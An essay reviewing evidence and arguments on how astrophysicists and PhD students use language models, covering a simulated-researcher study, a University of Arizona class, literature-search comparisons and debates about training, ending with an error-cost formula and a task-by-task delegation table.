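### Simulated astrophysicists

To find out which tasks benefit from AI, Huang had a small language model, Qwen3 8B, play 144 astrophysicists, from new graduate students to professors. The study drew 2,592 tasks from a collection of 3,000, divided equally among six kinds of work. The model did each task once "alone" and once under each of four styles of AI use, from cautious to overtrusting. The same model then graded the answers.

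Huang combined the grades into a score:

U = 0.55S + 0.25C − 0.35F + 0.10(0.5 − d) + 0.05b

S is the quality of the answer, C is 1 for a completed task, F is 1 for a catastrophic failure, d is the task's difficulty and b is a bonus for speed. The table shows how U changed with cautious use.

| Kind of task | Change in U |
|---|---|
| Creative problem solving | +0.047 |
| Checking and criticism | +0.016 |
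| Extracting and summarising | +0.014 |
| Debugging code | +0.013 |
| Writing and editing | +0.004 |
| Derivation and reasoning | −0.083 |

The average change in U was +0.0017. Huang did not measure speed and instead gave cautious use a bonus of b = 0.08, which adds 0.004 to U. Without the bonus, the average would be slightly negative and the gain in writing would disappear. The average does not differ clearly from zero with or without the bonus.

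The large loss on derivations did not recur when DeepSeek-R1 8B played the researchers. All four styles of AI use improved derivations instead.

The bigger problem is that nobody in the experiment received any help. The "assisted" researcher was the same model told to behave as if it had an AI draft, but no draft existed. The simulated professor and student also had the same knowledge, because only their job descriptions differed. Huang says the study doesn't measure human productivity. It shows how instructions about checking change a small model's answers, so it isn't a basis for deciding what a real student should delegate.

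### Real astronomers

Few studies have measured how much AI tools help working astronomers. Hyk and colleagues recorded what staff at one institute thought of a literature bot, but not how much time it saved them. *Can LLMs Produce Original Astronomy Research in a Semester?* (Zabludoff, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to a test of whole projects, a class at the University of Arizona in autumn 2025. Seven first-year PhD students each used language models to attempt a publishable project on galaxies, mostly outside their own specialty.

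All seven finished a draft with new results, but none was ready to submit. About half thought the models had saved them time, but these are impressions, since most had used the models for only five to ten hours in total and the class had no comparison group. False citations, links or summaries appeared about 20% of the time.

One student's simulation gave unphysical results because AI models had mixed parameters from two papers when describing the Milky Way's tidal field. The student found the mistake after ChatGPT and Gemini had failed to. In another project, ChatGPT correctly inferred from a plot of a triple star's energy and angular momentum that an equation in the code was wrong. Models also made up missing measurement uncertainties, often by taking 10% of the measured value, and a newcomer to the field could easily accept such a number.

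In a separate experiment, people and models searched the literature for eight projects. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) reports that less than 6% of the references overlapped. Of every 100 references from the mid-2025 models, three did not exist and 64 were real papers cited with at least one wrong detail. The small overlap is a reason to use a model for a second search, which may find papers the expert missed, but not for the only search.

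### Hogg's premises

David Hogg, an astrophysicist at New York University, dislikes hearing that a model does something "better than a graduate student", a phrase that treats students as labour. His argument about AI in *Why do we do astrophysics?* (2026) rests on several premises, some stronger than others.

He starts from the principle that people are always ends and never merely means. A professor should give a student a task because the student will benefit, not just because somebody has to do it. By this principle, professors shouldn't take instructive work away from students, but equally they shouldn't give students drudgery that teaches them nothing, so they can still use agents for some tasks.

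Hogg's next premise is that astrophysics has no "clinical value". Nothing depends on whether the universe is 13.77 or 13.79 billion years old. He allows one exception, the search for asteroids that might hit Earth. The premise matters because curing a disease faster could justify some loss of training, while most of astrophysics has no comparable reason to hurry.

Hogg then claims that astrophysicists don't do their work to find out the answers. He argues that anyone who can get a PhD in the subject could earn enough in finance to pay several astrophysicists, who would find the answers faster, so people who stay must want to do astrophysics. This is the weakest step, because someone who wants to take part in finding an answer can still care what it is. Hogg also expects the least agreement on this step.

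However, astronomers are funded by what are effectively gifts, many from the public, so they mustn't waste money. Hogg therefore accepts that they can't just ignore a model that can do something important efficiently.

He rejects both extreme policies, letting machines do most of the research and banning them. Under the first, people would stop becoming astrophysicists, because they learn the work only by doing something new. A ban would require constant policing and violate academic freedom. He offers no complete policy in between, but passes on a colleague's rule of thumb to use a model only as you would use a colleague who isn't a co-author. Such a colleague might help you find a paper or speed up your code, but wouldn't write the code or your introduction.

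Schwartz's project clearly breaks this rule, and he would have listed Claude as a co-author if arXiv had allowed it. The rule also doesn't account for how easy the work is to check. It would forbid using an agent to translate a program that has an exact reference, one of the safest jobs to delegate.

### Learning through confusion

In *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026), Minas Karamanis, a cosmology postdoc at Berkeley, imagines two students, Alice and Bob, who each publish one sound paper in their first year. Alice struggled through the work herself, while Bob had an agent summarise the papers, fix the code and write the text. Their supervisor sees no difference between them, but Bob is still a beginner without the agent.

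The story assumes that Bob learned nothing, so it can't prove that agents prevent learning. It also assumes that his supervisor never asks him to derive a step at the blackboard. Karamanis says that researchers like Bob can't explain why a term has the sign it does. If so, a good weekly meeting should expose the problem.

His main premise is that students learn by being confused, and that nobody can tell in advance which afternoon of debugging will teach them something. Schwartz partly agrees, calling such grunt work one of the main ways graduate students learn. In a study described in *The Good Thing About Hard Things*, a post on the Study Hacks Blog, people who solved fraction problems with ChatGPT did better at first than those without it, but worse once the researchers took it away. This gives the premise some experimental support, but a short exercise in school arithmetic is weak evidence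 about a five-year PhD.

Dependence on AI doesn't always grow with use. In *Teaching Astronomy with Large Language Models*, Ting and O'Briain (2025) found that final-year undergraduates relied on models less as the semester went on. Their course required students to document and reflect on their AI use, which Bob never had to do.

Researchers disagree about which struggles are worth keeping in a student's training. Moreno and colleagues argue that programming has crowded out training as a physicist in particle physics, and that students could spend that time on physical intuition and on judging whether a result is trustworthy. Students would still have to understand and validate their code. Hogg lists writing code among the things PhD students should do. *AI and the Research-Education Environment of Physics* (2026) partly supports his view, arguing that some work is better done by hand even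 when a machine could do it, because a PhD exists partly so that the student understands physics. In *The AI crisis for teaching* (2026), Douglas Scott, who teaches astronomy in Vancouver, likewise tells students to train their "own neural network", meaning their brains.

Karamanis also argues that "the supervision is the physics". He says Schwartz caught the suspicious logarithm because he had calculated similar terms by hand for years, and that a beginner with the same agent would have published a wrong paper. The project's record supports this. Karamanis also claims that stronger models won't remove the need for such a supervisor, but the evidence for that is mixed. In the nine-loop calculation, the people giving instructions contributed almost no physics during the work, but the result became credible only when an expert validated it. The need for expertise may therefore shift from guiding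 the work to checking it.

Karamanis uses agents himself. He accepts them as sounding boards or for looking up a plotting command, but objects when they choose the method, interpret the data or write the argument. He says his colleagues use agents well because they did their training first.

Others disagree about how many students the field will need. In *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models*, Rao (2026) predicts that postdoctoral jobs will disappear and routine PhDs will follow, leaving astronomers free to think. His prediction assumes that astrophysicists mostly write papers instead of doing astrophysics, and that AI can only write the papers. He calls both assumptions extreme. He suggests that future astronomers might earn their doctorates on the job, but doesn't explain why anyone would hire them before they had the skills.

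Michael Brenner, a Harvard physicist who also works at Google, concludes the opposite in Harvard Gazette's *I don’t know if this is going to turn out well* (2026), that universities should want more students if AI makes them more effective. He also thinks people must decide what is true, which can be slow. He spent five days on a computer-assisted proof about the equations of fluid flow and still wasn't quite convinced.

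### The truth or the people

Garraffo challenges the idea that the process matters more than the answer. Sokol asked her about a 1934 glass plate on which Muriel Mussells Seyfert had marked hundreds of galaxies by hand, and about the prospect of people no longer making such discoveries themselves. Garraffo replied that the work had clearly been tedious and that she loves "to chase the truth". She said that astronomers should use tools if they find it faster and better, and that hiding the truth so that people can feel they discovered it would be "very narcissistic".

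This is a good reply to Hogg's claim that nobody does astrophysics for the answers. It is less effective against Karamanis, because a field that stops training people may lose the ability to recognise a true answer. Garraffo would also like to keep a role for people, with models solving the equations while humans choose the questions and have the fun of interpreting the results. She said "we have to press the brakes" if models go beyond that.

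Rafael Martínez-Galarza, her deputy at AstroAI, sees science as a social activity, by and for humans. He would find it more rewarding to work on a problem for months with a person than for minutes with a brilliant chatbot. He uses Claude for code and says he benefits from it because he learned to program and supervise students before it existed. Away from his students, he admitted to Sokol that he could turn much of what he discusses with them into prompts and get results sooner, but he questioned whether he wanted that.

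His view depends on Hogg's premise that astrophysics is not urgent. It also doesn't explain why the public should pay more for a slower result, unless the money is also meant to support training or shared work. Garraffo and Martínez-Galarza could still agree to delegate many tasks, since automating a file conversion doesn't hide the truth or end a collaboration. They would disagree about whether to give an agent a problem that a student could also solve, but months later.

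### A decision by task

A rough calculation helps to separate visible time savings from real ones. Let h be the hours a task takes by hand and a the hours it takes with an agent, including checks. If p_h and p_a are the chances that a serious error survives, and putting it right costs c hours, delegation saves time when

a + p_a c < h + p_h c

Suppose an analysis takes 20 hours by hand or 8 with an agent. The chance that an error survives is 5% by hand and 15% with the agent, and a surviving error adds 200 hours of work. The expected total is then 30 hours by hand and 38 with the agent, so delegating takes 8 hours longer on average. If a two-hour test on a problem with a known answer cuts the agent's 15% to 5%, its expected total falls to 20 hours, which is 10 fewer than by hand.

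Students learn by doing some of the work by hand, so a task that a professor can reasonably delegate may be wrong for a student to delegate. The table applies this to the tasks covered so far. Its recommendations are judgments based on evidence from 2025 and 2026.

| Task | Cost of an error | Ease of checking | What a student learns by doing it | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot labels, syntax, file formats | Low | Easy, by looking | Little | Delegate |
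| Literature search | Medium: repeated work or a false claim of novelty | Easy for each reference, hard for missing papers | Who found what, and where the field disagrees | Search both ways, and read the key papers yourself |
| Translating a trusted program | Medium | Easy: run both versions | Numerical methods and the physics in the code | Delegate; a student should write one part by hand |
| Repeating a standard data analysis | Medium | Fairly easy if a published value exists | How the instrument distorts the data | A student does it once by hand, then delegates |
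| New analysis code | High: silent errors spread to every result | Hard without injected signals or solved cases | How to turn a physical idea into a test | Write the tests first; delegate only parts you can test |
| Choosing the sample, priors and corrections | High: can reverse the conclusion | Hard: several choices may look reasonable | Judgment about data | A person decides; the agent runs the alternatives |
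| Long derivation by a known method | High if the starting formula is wrong | Moderate with limiting cases or a simulation | Which terms matter and which results look wrong | An expert can delegate; a student derives the central formula |
| Choosing the question | High: months of work | Very hard until the project is over | Scientific taste | Ask the agent for ideas, and choose yourself |
| Interpreting the result and writing the argument | High: misleads readers | Hard for anyone who did not follow the work | How to defend a claim | Write it yourself; use the agent for criticism and language |
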